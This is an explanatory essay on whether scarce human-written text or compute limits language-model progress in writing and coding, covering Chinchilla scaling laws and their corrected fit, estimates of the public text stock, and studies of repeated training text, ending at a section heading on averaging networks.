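# Is data or compute the bottleneck as language models near human level in writing and coding?

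## What is the claim, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It can answer a typed question or write code from a description of the software. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers build them by tuning a neural network, which is a very large adjustable mathematical function, on an enormous collection of prose and code, most of it written by people.

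According to a forecast that has circulated for some years, language models will improve more slowly at writing and coding once they approach human competence. More computing power would not fix the slowdown, because the models learn these skills from human work and a bigger data centre does not produce more of it. Chess and Go programs, by contrast, can play against themselves, so more computing gives them more games to learn from, and they surpassed the best human players long ago.

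The forecast concerns *depth*, meaning how good a model is at its best within one domain, rather than *breadth*, the number of domains it can handle. A model gains depth when it writes a better short story than it could last year, and breadth when it picks up Portuguese tax law. A model can easily be strong in one and weak in the other. In *The shape of AGI* (Windows on Theory, 2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak gives the example of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model that year, which scored above the median in about 20 Advanced Placement exams, taken by American high-school students, yet lost at tic-tac-toe and did not recognise that it had lost.

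### How a language model is made

In *pretraining*, the first stage, developers cut a huge and mostly human-written body of text into *tokens*, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) could take in 2,048 tokens at a time, or about three pages by the conversion in Boaz Barak's *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022). The model is given the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to make that token more probable next time. The average error of these predictions is the *loss*, and lower is better. The loss measures agreement with the original author, so a model cannot lower it by writing a better sentence than the author did.

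*Compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train or run a model. Barak cites estimates of about 10^23 FLOP for training GPT-3.5 and 10^25 for GPT-4. Researchers have found that a model's loss varies fairly regularly with its size, the amount of data and the compute, and a *scaling law* is a fitted formula that predicts the loss from these three quantities. Such a formula can help show whether data or compute is scarce. A model is *data-limited* if it would gain more from additional suitable data than from additional compute, and *compute-limited* in the opposite case. The definition specifies suitable data because low-quality text, such as spam, is unlikely to run out.

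Later stages of training include *fine-tuning* and *reinforcement learning* (RL). Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers that people wrote for the purpose. In RL, the model makes attempts, receives a score for each, and changes so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. A *verifier* is a procedure that judges an attempt without a human. In Go, it can apply the rules to determine who won, and for a computer program, it can run software tests to check whether the program works. The task, the setting in which the model attempts it, and the verifier together make up an *RL environment*. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* likens this to a video game for AI models. Nobody has an exact verifier for a short story, so developers use a *reward model*, a second model that has learned from human judgements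 how to score outputs.

*Synthetic data* is training data produced by a model or a program. In mathematics, as Transformer explains, an AI system can generate many problems and keep only those whose answers pass a check, which works because checking an answer is easier than finding one. The purest example is *self-play*, in which a program produces its own data by playing against copies of itself. A learner may also need less data. *Sample efficiency* is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, and people are very sample-efficient. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, many orders of magnitude less than Waymo needed for its self-driving cars.

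### The four premises

Spelled out, the forecast consists of four statements:

1. Models get their skill at writing and coding by imitating human work.
2. That work is finite in amount and human in quality.
3. Compute cannot manufacture a replacement for it, as it can in games.
4. Gains in depth therefore slow near human competence, even while compute keeps growing.

The premise about imitation is close to a description of pretraining, and the skills of early models fit it. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* points out that the first generation did well where the internet had many examples, such as recipes, gift ideas and advertising copy, and failed at coding and mathematics, where good examples were sparse. But the premise has to hold for the finished model, which has usually gone through reinforcement learning as well, and to the extent that the model learned from its own scored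 attempts, it was not imitating anyone.

People have written a finite amount of text, and its quality is limited by human ability. It is unclear whether either limit holds back models at their current level of skill, and one could do so without the other.

The claim depends mostly on the third premise, since this is where writing and coding are supposed to differ from chess. According to the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, self-play works for Go because the game is a completely self-contained environment, and it may prove valuable for generating code. The newsletter says self-play can't be expected to bring indefinite improvement in an open-ended task such as translation, and that domains that gain a lot from it should be "the exception rather than the rule". If this is right, the premise could be false for code and true for prose, and a forecast that treats the two alike would be wrong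 about one of them.

The fourth statement is the conclusion, and it follows from the other three only if nothing else, such as a jump in sample efficiency, makes up for the missing data. According to the blog Dynomight, a common reply to worries about a "data wall" is that humans reach excellent language and reasoning on far less text than models see, so more text cannot be the only route.

One must also say what "slow" means. On Barak's account the capability of AI systems has grown, to a first approximation, with the logarithm of compute. Written as a formula:

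capability ≈ a + b × log₁₀(compute)

Under this rule, every tenfold increase in compute raises skill by the same step, b, so each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before. GPT-4 used about a hundred times the training compute of GPT-3.5, which makes two steps, and Barak judged the difference to be about that between a college student and a high-school student. Each extra unit of compute therefore adds less than the last at every level of skill. For the forecast to hold, b itself must fall as a model nears human competence, and it must fall because of data. The growing compute needed for each new model is not evidence of that, since it would grow even if b stayed constant.

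### Running out of text, and running out of better text

People who argue that data is the bottleneck often conflate two claims. One is that the text will run out. The other is that models have nothing better than human work to learn from, even if there is plenty of text.

Donald Hobson (2022), in *A Data limited future*, gives an example of the supply version alone. He considers the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. By his count the archive holds 240 questions, 12 a year over 20 years, which is too few to train a neural network to do much. But he does not doubt that an AI could score 100 per cent if aliens handed over a billion similar questions with answers. Almost no human entrant scores that high, but in his example the AI needs only more questions of the ordinary human kind to do it.

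The journalist Timothy B. Lee illustrates the ceiling version by itself with an imagined physics student in Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*. She reaches the frontier of the subject after 20 textbooks. Another 180 would give her many more words but very little that she does not already know, so they would not give her a superhuman grasp of physics. Lee suspects that models will plateau around human level on many tasks for the same reason, though he allows that the shortage of training data could prove illusory once models learn more from each document.

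The supply version would be wrong if developers found ten times as much good text, or a method that learns as much from a tenth of it, but the ceiling version could still be true. The ceiling version would be wrong if a model became clearly better than the people it learned from, even if good text were still scarce. People who hold only the supply version also concede a good deal to their opponents. In *Will scaling work?*, a dialogue between a sceptic and a believer, the believer replies that anyone who objects only to the lack of data has accepted that a larger internet and a program of a few hundred lines would have produced a human-level mind. *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall?* lists the shortage of good training data and the possible limits of next-word prediction as separate reasons to expect a smaller jump between model generations.

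### Shortages of quantity, quality and coverage

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, uses a finer division, which he credits to Herbie Bradley. It appears in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026).

A shortage of *quantity* means too little data of the kind already in use. Davidson's examples of such data are more Wikipedia text and more RL coding environments at the difficulty developers already have. Higher-*quality* data shows the same skills at a higher average level. That could mean harder environments for code, or carefully edited essays instead of forum chatter for prose. Davidson also counts filtering out bad pages as a gain in quality.

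*Coverage* concerns knowledge and skills that are entirely missing from the data. In Davidson's example from finance, the training set may contain finished Excel models but nothing that shows an expert building one step by step. Software has a similar gap, because public code repositories preserve the working program but little of the debugging behind it. Prose does too, because published essays survive but the abandoned drafts and the editor's reasons for cutting a paragraph mostly do not.

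The supply version is about the quantity of data, while the ceiling version is about its quality at the upper end. Davidson describes a "human-quality ceiling", roughly the best data that can easily be derived from human experts or from things they have built. He expects improvement beyond that level to be harder, though possible. A gap in coverage, where people have a skill that the data doesn't record, fits neither version. The model has not reached any ceiling, because people do have the skill, and another trillion tokens of finished essays would not contain it. Somebody has to record the skill, or the model has to work it out by trial and error. Such a gap could easily be mistaken for a ceiling, since a model that has seen only finished work may stop improving before it reaches the level of the people who made it.

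### Early statements and early denials

No single person seems to have launched the forecast. Its pieces lie scattered through essays and comment threads from 2022 onwards.

Barak made two of these points in June 2022 but did not connect them. In explaining why robots lagged behind, he wrote that a robot's actions change its surroundings and that, unlike in chess, Go or Atari games, "we don't have an unlimited number of restarts". In a separate passage on the cost of training, he wrote that developers had nearly "maxed out" the available text, because 8 billion people can write only so much. He suggested video, images and computer-generated simulations as other sources of data.

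Hobson's essay followed in August and came closer to making the whole argument. He expected language models to get better, "but not that much better", because they already used most of the good text. He thought AI would master anything it could practise blindly for a million rounds, including any computer game. He took the imitation premise literally for code, predicting that a model pretrained on code would output existing algorithms with minor adjustments that any competent programmer could make. Humans would keep their advantage in data efficiency, and he thought this situation could plausibly last more than a decade.

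His readers objected at once. Logan Zoellner answered that self-play allows "literally limitless amounts of data", and that models were already weakly superhuman in domains where the data had run out. Another commenter, tailcalled, limited the claim about self-play to "things you can efficiently simulate/efficiently practice on". Much of the later dispute is about which things those are. Hobson accepted the point for Go and for formal proofs, which a computer can check, but not for fusion reactors. He argued that a human engineer runs a simulation to learn something, whereas training a network will turn up designs that exploit the simulation's flaws. A simulator would have to be broad and accurate enough to withstand millions of such attempts, and take little enough compute to run that many times, which he said is hard to build.

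In November 2022, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI projected in *Will we run out of ML data?* that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026, and said that this might slow progress. In the later *Will we run out of data?*, Epoch AI projected that developers would use up the full stock of text in perhaps 2028.

*What will GPT-2030 look like?* (Steinhardt, 2023) is the clearest early denial. Steinhardt saw "no strong reason" to expect capabilities to level out at or below human level, and he forecast superhuman coding by 2030. He accepted the second premise, that natural text was running short, but rejected the third because he expected other kinds of data, including synthetic data, to keep datasets growing.

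Barak's 2023 essay reaches a conclusion close to the forecast's without relying on its premises. He did not expect AI to leap from novice to complete dominance as it had in chess, because he expected logarithmic progress and because any job draws on many skills. Each skill may improve abruptly, but at different times, so their average rises gradually. He mentions running out of data only as one of the things that might bend the trend line. If gains do slow near human level, we therefore cannot conclude from the slowdown alone that data caused it.

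Lee, writing in late 2023, focused on how chess differs from tasks such as translating a document or inventing a technology. The best chess program then had a rating of 3545, against 2839 for Magnus Carlsen, the top human player. Chess has perfect information and simple, deterministic rules, so better algorithms and more computing power can always produce a stronger player. Lee argued that the other tasks depend at least as much on knowledge, and that new knowledge comes from slow trials in the world, as when Thomas Edison tested 1,600 materials for a light-bulb filament. He still thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually surpass people at almost all cognitive tasks. His argument applies better to physics and product design than to programming, where the computer itself can run trials, often in seconds.

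A year later the economist Scott Sumner made a similar point on Econlib. He guessed that someone who has absorbed ten well-chosen economics books and then reads a hundred more would not know even twice as much economics, which is the ceiling version of the claim. He then cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's new model, Orion, had fallen short of expectations, partly on coding questions outside its training. He attributed the lull to diminishing returns from more data and also mentioned the "data wall", which belongs to the supply version.

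The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied in the comments that returns had diminished from the start, and that the power laws developers used to plan their models already allowed for this. He said the important questions were how fast returns diminished and why. He added that those who had declared all text used up in 2020–2022 were wrong, since developers reported training on a few million books when Google Books held closer to a few hundred million. Sumner answered that his scepticism about the pace may have been correct, "but perhaps for the wrong reason". The lull did not last. According to 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, reinforcement learning had by early 2025 turned models that could hardly multiply two numbers into ones that could win coding competitions.

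## When does training run short of data rather than compute?

Whether the world has enough text for training depends on how much of it a training run with a given amount of compute can use. The usual rule for estimating this comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They trained over 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion *parameters*, the network's adjustable numbers, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They found that to get the lowest loss for the compute used, model size and the amount of data should grow in equal proportion as compute increases.

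Until then, developers had followed a rule that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020. Under that rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times bigger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Text would hardly ever run short, because going from GPT-3's 300 billion tokens to 300 trillion would take roughly a hundred billion times as much compute. Under the newer rule, the demand for data grows with the square root of compute, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as much text.

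Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had used about the same compute to train 280 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher by more than 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Gopher was short of data only because its developers had trained it on too little text, when plenty more was available.

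### The Chinchilla formula

One of the team's three methods was to fit a formula to the final losses of all the runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants that the researchers estimate from the runs. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. Its published value is 1.69, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among about five equally likely tokens. A/N^α is the penalty for limited network size, and B/D^β is the penalty for limited training text. The exponents α and β set how fast each penalty shrinks as N and D grow. Because the terms are added, a bigger network does not reduce the data penalty.

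Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the compute for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens is C ≈ 6ND. Doubling either the parameters or the tokens doubles the compute.

These two formulas give "data-limited" and "compute-limited" an exact meaning. Suppose a developer gets one per cent more compute. It can enlarge the network and keep the same text, which lowers the loss in proportion to αA/N^α, or train the same network on new text, which lowers it in proportion to βB/D^β. The model is data-limited if the new text lowers the loss more, and compute-limited if the larger network does, since it then already has more text than it can exploit at its size. When the two gains are equal, the model is *compute-optimal*, and no other split of the same budget would give a lower loss. A developer at that point with text in reserve will increase network size and text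 together and is limited only by its compute budget, but one with no text left becomes data-limited as soon as it adds compute.

### What doubling each input buys

The published constants for Chinchilla's scaling law are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters, the parameter term of the loss is about 0.08, and with its 1.4 trillion training tokens, the data term is about 0.16. Doubling the parameters would cut the loss by 0.018, while doubling the data would cut it by 0.029 for the same extra compute. On these numbers, Chinchilla was still data-limited, although it was designed to be compute-optimal.

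This odd result comes from a mistake in the original fit. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a chart in the original paper and refitted the formula. Their constants differed considerably from the originals, most of all in the data term. The original team later confirmed that it had averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made the fitting program stop too early. The early stop also explains why the team reported such narrow margins of error. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that margins that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, but the team had probably done fewer than 500. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 added to the error.

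| Chinchilla: 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | Published constants | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.690 | 1.817 |
| Parameter term | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Data term | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| Fall in loss from doubling parameters | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| Fall in loss from doubling data | 0.029 | 0.017 |

With the corrected constants (A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478, β = 0.3658), the two gains are almost equal, so Chinchilla was about compute-optimal. The implied optimum falls from around 70 tokens per parameter with the faulty constants to around 20 with the corrected ones, which matches both Chinchilla's actual ratio and the results of the team's other two methods.

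The faulty fit greatly affects projections of when text will run out. Hoffmann and colleagues used two of their methods to project how many training tokens a model with 10 trillion parameters would need. One method gave 292 trillion, and the other, which used the faulty fit, gave 1,425 trillion. The first figure is close to current estimates of all usable public text, while the second is several times larger.

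*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows why the gap widens at larger scale. The best ratio of tokens to parameters is proportional to C^((α−β)/(α+β)), where C is the compute budget. If α and β are equal, the exponent is zero and the best ratio remains 20 tokens per parameter at any budget. The faulty fit had α well above β, so its recommended ratio rose with compute.

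### Can a big enough network do without the text?

Suppose a developer has a compute-optimal model and wants to reach the same loss with less text, using as many parameters as that takes. In the extreme case the number of parameters is infinite and the parameter term vanishes. The data term may then grow until it fills the gap. At the compute-optimal point the parameter term is β/α times the data term, so the amount of data can shrink by a factor of

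((α + β)/α)^(1/β)

An infinitely large model could match Chinchilla with about 8.5 times less data according to the published constants, or about 7.1 times less according to the corrected ones. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports a separate fit to runs on a different collection of web text, with both exponents at about 0.353, which also gives 7.1. At that factor, the infinitely large model would still need roughly 200 billion tokens.

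If a developer has used all its text and keeps adding compute, the whole increase has to go into parameters. The table below, calculated from the corrected constants, starts from a compute-optimal model. It compares each increase in compute with the smaller increase that would have given the same improvement if there had been enough new text.

| Extra compute, spent on parameters alone | Equivalent increase with enough new text |
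|---|---|
| 10 times | 6 times |
| 100 times | 19 times |
| 1,000 times | 34 times |
| No limit | 56 times |

The first tenfold increase in compute beyond the limit loses little efficiency, but by the third the loss is severe, and further increases gain almost nothing. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos and colleagues did a similar calculation for a fixed stock of 300 trillion tokens. They found that larger networks could provide gains equivalent to up to two more orders of magnitude of ordinary scaling, but this would take two to three orders of magnitude of compute. They thought this would sustain progress at a falling rate for three to six years before a plateau. On this account, running out of text produces the kind of gradual slowdown that the forecast describes, but the slowdown begins at a certain amount of compute, and models need not be near human level at that point.

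In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated that a person has heard and read about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while the leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. That makes people at least 50,000 times more sample-efficient, and perhaps a million times. Patel argued that the brain's size, a common explanation, accounts for only a small part of this gap. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, against perhaps 5 trillion parameters in a leading model, and larger models do learn more from each token, but by the Chinchilla formula even infinite parameters would reduce the data needed only by a factor of about ten. He concluded that humans must be on "a different scaling curve altogether".

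The difference between a factor of 7 and a factor of 10 doesn't matter when the gap is 50,000. A better reason for caution is that the calculation uses the formula where it is least reliable. Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs out of their main fit because the formula described them badly. All five had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and some had losses up to 70 per cent higher than other models with similar compute. Nobody knows why. A model with infinite parameters would have a far lower ratio of tokens to parameters, so if those runs are any guide, even a sevenfold saving may be too optimistic.

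Recent work also questions the assumption that the penalties for limited model size and limited data add up independently. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a law in which they interact. On one set of runs, its error in extrapolating to larger models was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's, although the two were about equally accurate at the furthest extrapolation. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula fits its own data well but becomes less accurate the further it is extrapolated to more compute. The advice to scale size and data together has held up better than the formula's predictions of exact losses.

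### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that every token is new, but a developer can train the model on the same text several times, which helps for a few passes.

It also treats every token as equally good. The constants A, B and β describe one collection of text, and they are different for a better collection. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by Bi and colleagues which found that models need fewer tokens per parameter when the text is of higher quality. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls several-fold each year, and better data might explain most of that. For an experiment on Patel's site, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, the experimenters combined the publicly known training methods of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public text collections of each year, and concluded that most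 of the progress came from data. But they used at most 10^19 FLOP per model, tens of thousands of times less than Chinchilla took.

The constants are also specific to next-token prediction. *Diffusion* language models start from a masked or scrambled passage and refine many tokens together. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that their exponents were similar to those of next-token models, but that compute-optimal training used 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data. Another method could need much less data than next-token prediction, and Patel's comparison with people suggests that there is a lot of room for improvement.

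Finally, loss is an imperfect measure of skill. By the corrected formula, Chinchilla's loss was only about 0.026 lower than Gopher's, little more than one per cent, but Chinchilla scored over 7 points higher on MMLU. Average loss can fall only slightly while a model improves greatly at something that few tokens depend on, such as the one step in a proof that is hard to guess. A model can also lower its loss by learning the habits of forum posters, without getting any better at writing or coding. Comparing the losses of two models trained on different collections requires testing both on the same text, and the choice of text favours one of them. A developer can therefore use the formula to predict that new text would lower the loss, but not how much better the model's essays would be.

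### How much public text is there?

Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimated the stock of text on the indexed web by first estimating the number of pages in Google's index. They chose 100 words, measured how often each occurs in a large sample of web pages, and looked up how many results Google reports for it. If a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index holds about 250 billion pages. This was their median estimate, with a plausible range of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. The average page in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. After allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, they estimated the stock at 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 per cent range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

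Much of that text is junk. Other researchers had found that models do best when developers discard a large part of the deduplicated web text. Villalobos and colleagues judged from these experiments that 10 to 40 per cent of the deduplicated text is worth using. They then adjusted upwards for repetition, assuming that training on the same text several times is worth as much as training once on three to five times as much text. *Will we run out of data?* puts the resulting stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

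So the 300 trillion figure counts the same pages several times. The quality filter alone leaves roughly 50 trillion to 200 trillion distinct tokens. Raising the 300 trillion further to allow for repetition would count the repetition twice.

For the demand side they used two projections and gave each equal weight. One extended the past trend, in which the largest training sets grew 2.4-fold a year, from about 10 trillion tokens in 2024. The other began with a forecast of training compute and assumed 20 tokens per parameter, which gives

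D = √(20C/6)

A stock of 300 trillion tokens is enough for a compute-optimal run of about 3 × 10^28 FLOP. Their own figure is 5 × 10^28 FLOP, several thousand times Barak's figure for GPT-4. It is higher because they expected the stock to be nearer 400 trillion tokens by the time developers reached this scale, which they forecast for 2028, with an 80 per cent range of 2026 to 2032.

Most of the assumptions matter less than one might expect because demand for data grows so quickly. If Common Crawl overrepresents English, and the true share of English on the web is 20 per cent instead of 45, the stock would be 2.25 times larger, which would add about one year of scaling. Villalobos told Nature in 2024 that even ten times as much text would allow only around three more years. His team assumed that the web grows by 0 to 10 per cent a year. Even over a decade, doubling the upper figure would add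 little text compared with the growth in demand.

The most important assumption is how much text developers use to train a model of a given size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for reaching the lowest loss on a fixed training budget. Developers also pay to run the model for users, and a small model is cheaper to run. Many therefore *overtrain*, giving a small model far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that developers would use up the stock of text by 2027 if they overtrained by a factor of five, and by 2025 if they overtrained by a factor of a hundred.

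A developer that overtrains and runs out of text at one of these earlier dates can still use more compute by training a larger model on the same text, moving back towards 20 tokens per parameter. It gives up the convenience of a small model, but the loss keeps falling as the formula predicts. The shortage reduces what the best possible model can do only when a compute-optimal run needs more text than exists.

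### Training sets in 2025 and 2026

Extending the 2.4-fold annual trend from 10 trillion tokens in 2024 gives about 24 trillion for 2025 and 58 trillion for 2026. The disclosed figures for 2025 were higher. According to *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025), a small model in Alibaba's Qwen3 series was pretrained on 36 trillion tokens. The evidence for 2026 is less clear. Four of the open models described in *K2-Horizon* (2026) were trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. Their developers also report about 10 trillion synthetic tokens for pretraining, so they did not rely on human text alone.

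Even the Qwen3 figure is only 12 per cent of the 300 trillion-token stock. But neither project shows how much data the largest developers use, and those developers have stopped publishing such numbers. Patel's "tens to hundreds of trillions" is an outsider's estimate, and the range is so wide that the stock could be barely touched or nearly used up. Another rough guess can be made from his figure of about 5 trillion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model of that size would need 100 trillion tokens and 3 × 10^27 FLOP. That would be a third of the stock, and at the old rate of growth, training would use all of it about a year and a quarter later. This guess is loose because the 20-token rule comes from *dense* models, which use all their parameters on every token, and many large models now use only a fraction.

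Open models are small for the amount of text they are trained on. The K2-Horizon model with 32 billion parameters was trained on nearly 700 tokens per parameter, about 34 times the Chinchilla ratio. The smallest, with 3.7 billion parameters, was trained on almost 6,000 per parameter. The figure for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, was 214. Developers who were short of general text would hardly use it this way. By the definition above, these models are compute-limited, since a larger network would lower their loss more than using the same compute to train on new text. Open models, at least, had not run into a general shortage of text by late 2026.

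### Code, private text and speech

The total is a poor guide to whether a particular skill is short of examples, and code is much scarcer than prose. Hoffmann and colleagues list 3.1 terabytes of code from GitHub, the main site where programmers share code. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, 4 per cent of them code. That was 0.13 of one pass through the GitHub collection, so the whole collection must have held about 430 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 21.5 billion parameters, which would take about 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a tenth of what Chinchilla used.

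This was one developer's collection in 2022, and there is more code now. The compute that a collection can absorb grows with the square of its size, so ten times as much code would support a hundred times as much compute, or 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is still less than GPT-4 used. The team also trained models on GitHub code alone and found that data and parameters should grow at nearly the same rate, so the rule applies to code as well. Nobody has to train on code alone, and a model can apply what it learns from prose to code. Still, if we count only human examples, the supply version of the forecast is much stronger for code.

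Edited prose has a larger reserve. The same collection held 4 million books, or about 560 billion tokens by the same arithmetic (140,000 per book). If Gwern is right that Google Books holds a few hundred million volumes, each hundred million would add 14 trillion tokens, though many volumes will be duplicates or legally unavailable.

Private text is more plentiful still. *Will we run out of data?* estimates the text on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and Reddit, divides each figure by that site's share of web traffic, and averages the results to get 760 trillion tokens for platforms of this kind. The paper treats this total as accurate only to within a factor of ten. It also estimates a stock of over a quadrillion tokens of instant messages, starting from 100 billion messages a day on Meta's apps. That estimate is probably too low, because it counts 4.5 tokens for an average message of 5.66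 words, which would be about 7 tokens at the paper's own rate of 0.8 words per token. A year's email might add 625 trillion tokens if a tenth of it is original.

Including the platforms and messages could bring the raw total to 3 quadrillion tokens, which would delay the shortage by about a year and a half. The authors doubted that developers could use much of this text. Training on private messages would be a serious breach of privacy, the text is probably lower in quality than web text, and it is divided among rival companies. Another quadrillion chat messages also seem unlikely to teach a model to write better essays.

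Transcribed speech would add less training data than the volume of online video suggests. People upload over 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or about a trillion seconds a year, and speech carries at most four or five tokens a second. Even if somebody talked in every second of every video, ten years of uploads at this rate would hold no more than 40 trillion to 50 trillion tokens, only slightly more than the Qwen3 training set.

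Paying people to write new text would not help much with quantity either. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

### Websites that refuse

The estimates of public text assume that developers may use whatever they can find, but a growing number of site owners object. They restrict crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, by adding instructions to their sites' code or changing their terms of use. Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his colleagues measured the effect on three widely used collections of web text. Nature reported in December 2024 that, in the best and most often used sources, the share of tokens that crawlers were not supposed to take rose from under 3 per cent in 2023 to between 20 and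 33 per cent in 2024.

If a third of the whole stock disappeared, developers would run out of text only about half a year sooner at the old rate of growth. But the restrictions fall most heavily on the best sources, which matter most for depth in writing. A newspaper's archive contains edited prose that a developer can't replace with the same number of tokens from a forum. Developers keep the copies they already have when a site blocks their crawlers, so blocking mainly affects new writing at first. Court rulings may restrict developers further. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and eight more American newspapers followed in April 2024. OpenAI has said publicly that the Times's suit is without merit. If the publishers win, developers may have to pay for text that they had counted as free.

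## Can more compute make up for missing human text?

A developer that has run out of new text can still use more compute on the text it has. It can train on the same pages again, train several networks and combine them, or have a model rewrite the pages and train on the results. None of these methods requires a verifier, so they work for essays as well as code. Researchers have measured how much each method helps by training small models on much less text than usual and seeing how far extra compute makes up for the shortage.

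### Training on the same text again

For *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, some for up to 1,500 *epochs*, or passes through the training text. In one comparison, two models with 8.7 billion parameters each processed 178 billion tokens in total. One made a single pass through 178 billion tokens, while the other made four passes through 44 billion. The second model's loss on unseen text was only 0.5 per cent higher.

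To predict the value of further passes, the team kept the Chinchilla formula but replaced the number of training tokens with an effective number, D′:

D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

Here U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R\* is a constant that sets how quickly repeated text loses its value. The team estimated R\* at about 15. When R is small, D′ is close to U × (1 + R), so repeated text is nearly as good as new text. As R grows, D′ levels off at about 16 × U, however long training continues.

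| Passes through the text | Equivalent amount of new text, seen once |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 times |
| 4 | 3.7 times |
| 8 | 6.6 times |
| 16 | 10.5 times |
| 40 | 14.9 times |
| No limit | 16 times |

So training on the same text four times barely reduces quality, and by 40 passes there is little left to gain. Epoch AI's estimate of the stock already included these first few passes. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that mixing in Python code could help as much as doubling the text, even on tests of natural language alone. That is useful for a language with little text, but less so for English at the largest scale, because there is less code than prose.

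A more recent measurement is less favourable to repetition. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) compared each training run on repeated text with the amount of new text that gives the same loss. In their main experiment, with models of 23 million to 361 million parameters, a token on its second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a new one. But the average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of new ones after four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. The 2023 formula puts this point at about 25 passes.

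Chai and Xiong also found that repetition can do harm. About a quarter of the repeated runs they could check ended with a higher loss than a single pass through the same text. The 2023 formula rules this out because it never gives a repeated token a negative value. The best number of passes through a fixed collection of text fell as models grew, from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. This is a problem for a developer with no new text, who would like to increase both model size and the number of passes. In their experiments, the best use of extra compute was to increase the two together, but only up to five or six passes. Beyond that, more compute raised the loss.

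### Stronger regularisation

Loss rises with too many passes because the network *overfits*: it memorises accidental details of its training text that do not help it predict other text. Muennighoff and colleagues also saw this, for example in models trained for 44 passes, but they left it out of their formula because they expected better *regularisation* (techniques that discourage memorisation) to prevent it.

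Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested that expectation in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, using only 200 million tokens of web text but setting no limit on compute. With the standard recipe, the loss rose when they made too many passes over the data or used too many parameters. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

Their main remedy was *weight decay*, which shrinks the network's parameters slightly at every training step. A pattern then survives only if the text keeps reinforcing it, and a detail that occurs once tends to fade. Developers usually set the strength of weight decay to 0.1. The team found that the best value was 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters and 3.2, over 30 times the usual strength, for the two largest models. When they tuned it together with the number of passes and the learning rate (the size of each training step),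 larger models were always better. Their losses fitted the curve

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is the number of parameters in billions. As N grows, the second term vanishes and the loss approaches 3.43, the curve's *asymptote*. Kim and colleagues argue that when text is scarce and compute is plentiful, one should compare recipes by this limit rather than by their loss at a given budget. The limit is an extrapolation from four model sizes, although it moved by at most 0.02 when they repeated the exercise with different random seeds.

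### Averaging several networks

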